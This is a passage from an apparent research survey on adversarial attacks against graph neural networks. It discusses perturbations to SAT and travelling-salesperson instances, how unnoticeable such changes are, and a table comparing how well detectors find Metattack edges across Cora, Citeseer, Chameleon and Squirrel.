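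$$(v_1\lor v_2\lor\lnot v_3)\land(v_1\lor v_3)$$

is true if $v_1$ is true. A GNN can read it as a graph that connects each bracket to the terms inside it. An attacker who knows this solution may add or remove any terms, as long as each bracket keeps at least one term that the solution makes true. Deleting $v_2$ and $\lnot v_3$ removes two of the five edges, but the right answer is still "satisfiable".

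Changing 0.2% of the terms in this way made a GNN called NeuroSAT miss more than half of the satisfiable formulas. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore making real errors, and the researchers could show this without requiring the changed formulas to look like the originals.

In the second problem, the travelling salesperson problem, the model has to find the shortest route through a set of places. The attacker adds new places, which changes the right answer, but only where the new answer is easy to work out. Suppose the best route goes directly from $P$ to $Q$. A new place $Z$ belongs between them if the detour

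$$w(P,Z)+w(Z,Q)-w(P,Q)$$

is shorter than the same detour between any other pair of places, where $w$ is the distance. The researchers can then compare the model's route with the new best one. So a fair test doesn't require the answer to stay the same, only that the researchers know what it is.

Geisler and colleagues treat a larger budget as a measure of how far the test problems may differ from the training problems, and they hold that it does not make a problem invalid. Mujkanovic and colleagues leave such tasks out of their discussion of unnoticeability for the same reason. But an attack can be noticeable even when the correct answer is known. A delivery firm would probably notice five unfamiliar addresses on its list, even if the best route through them was known.

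Researchers could use tasks with known answers to test whether one measure can serve both purposes. They would generate many attacks that pass a given limit on appearance and count how many change the right answer. Gosch and colleagues did this for the degree test on synthetic graphs and found that the test made almost no difference to over-robustness. Repeating the experiment with homophily, DeltaCon or a trained detector would show whether any of them protects the true class better.

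### One number for every graph

Jo and colleagues' results are a direct reason to doubt that a single simple measure can work on every graph. The table shows how well four methods separated Metattack's edges from genuine ones at an attack rate of 10%. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. The top row gives each graph's homophily by class.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
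| Homophily | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of features | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.454 |
| Model based on degree | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.950 | 0.969 |
| Model based on clustering | 0.644 | 0.708 | 0.926 | 0.970 |
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.970 |

An observer who compared features would find most of Metattack's edges in the citation graphs but do no better than chance on Squirrel. The reverse would be true for an observer who compared degrees. Detection also depends on the attack. On Cora, the degree model scored 0.880 against Structack, which is designed to link poorly connected nodes, but only 0.549 against Metattack.

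LEO did well on all four graphs, which supports using one trained method widely. But the same score can mean different things on different graphs. Undisguised edges added at random scored 0.894 on Cora and 0.976 on Squirrel, so with a limit of 0.9 they would count as noticeable on Squirrel but not on Cora.

A universal limit would have to work on graphs that were not used to choose it. Researchers could choose a limit that separates the attacks analysts found from those they missed on several citation graphs, then apply it unchanged to social networks and transaction records. If it still separated the two groups, one number would be enough. Otherwise, each application would need its own limit, and perhaps its own measure.
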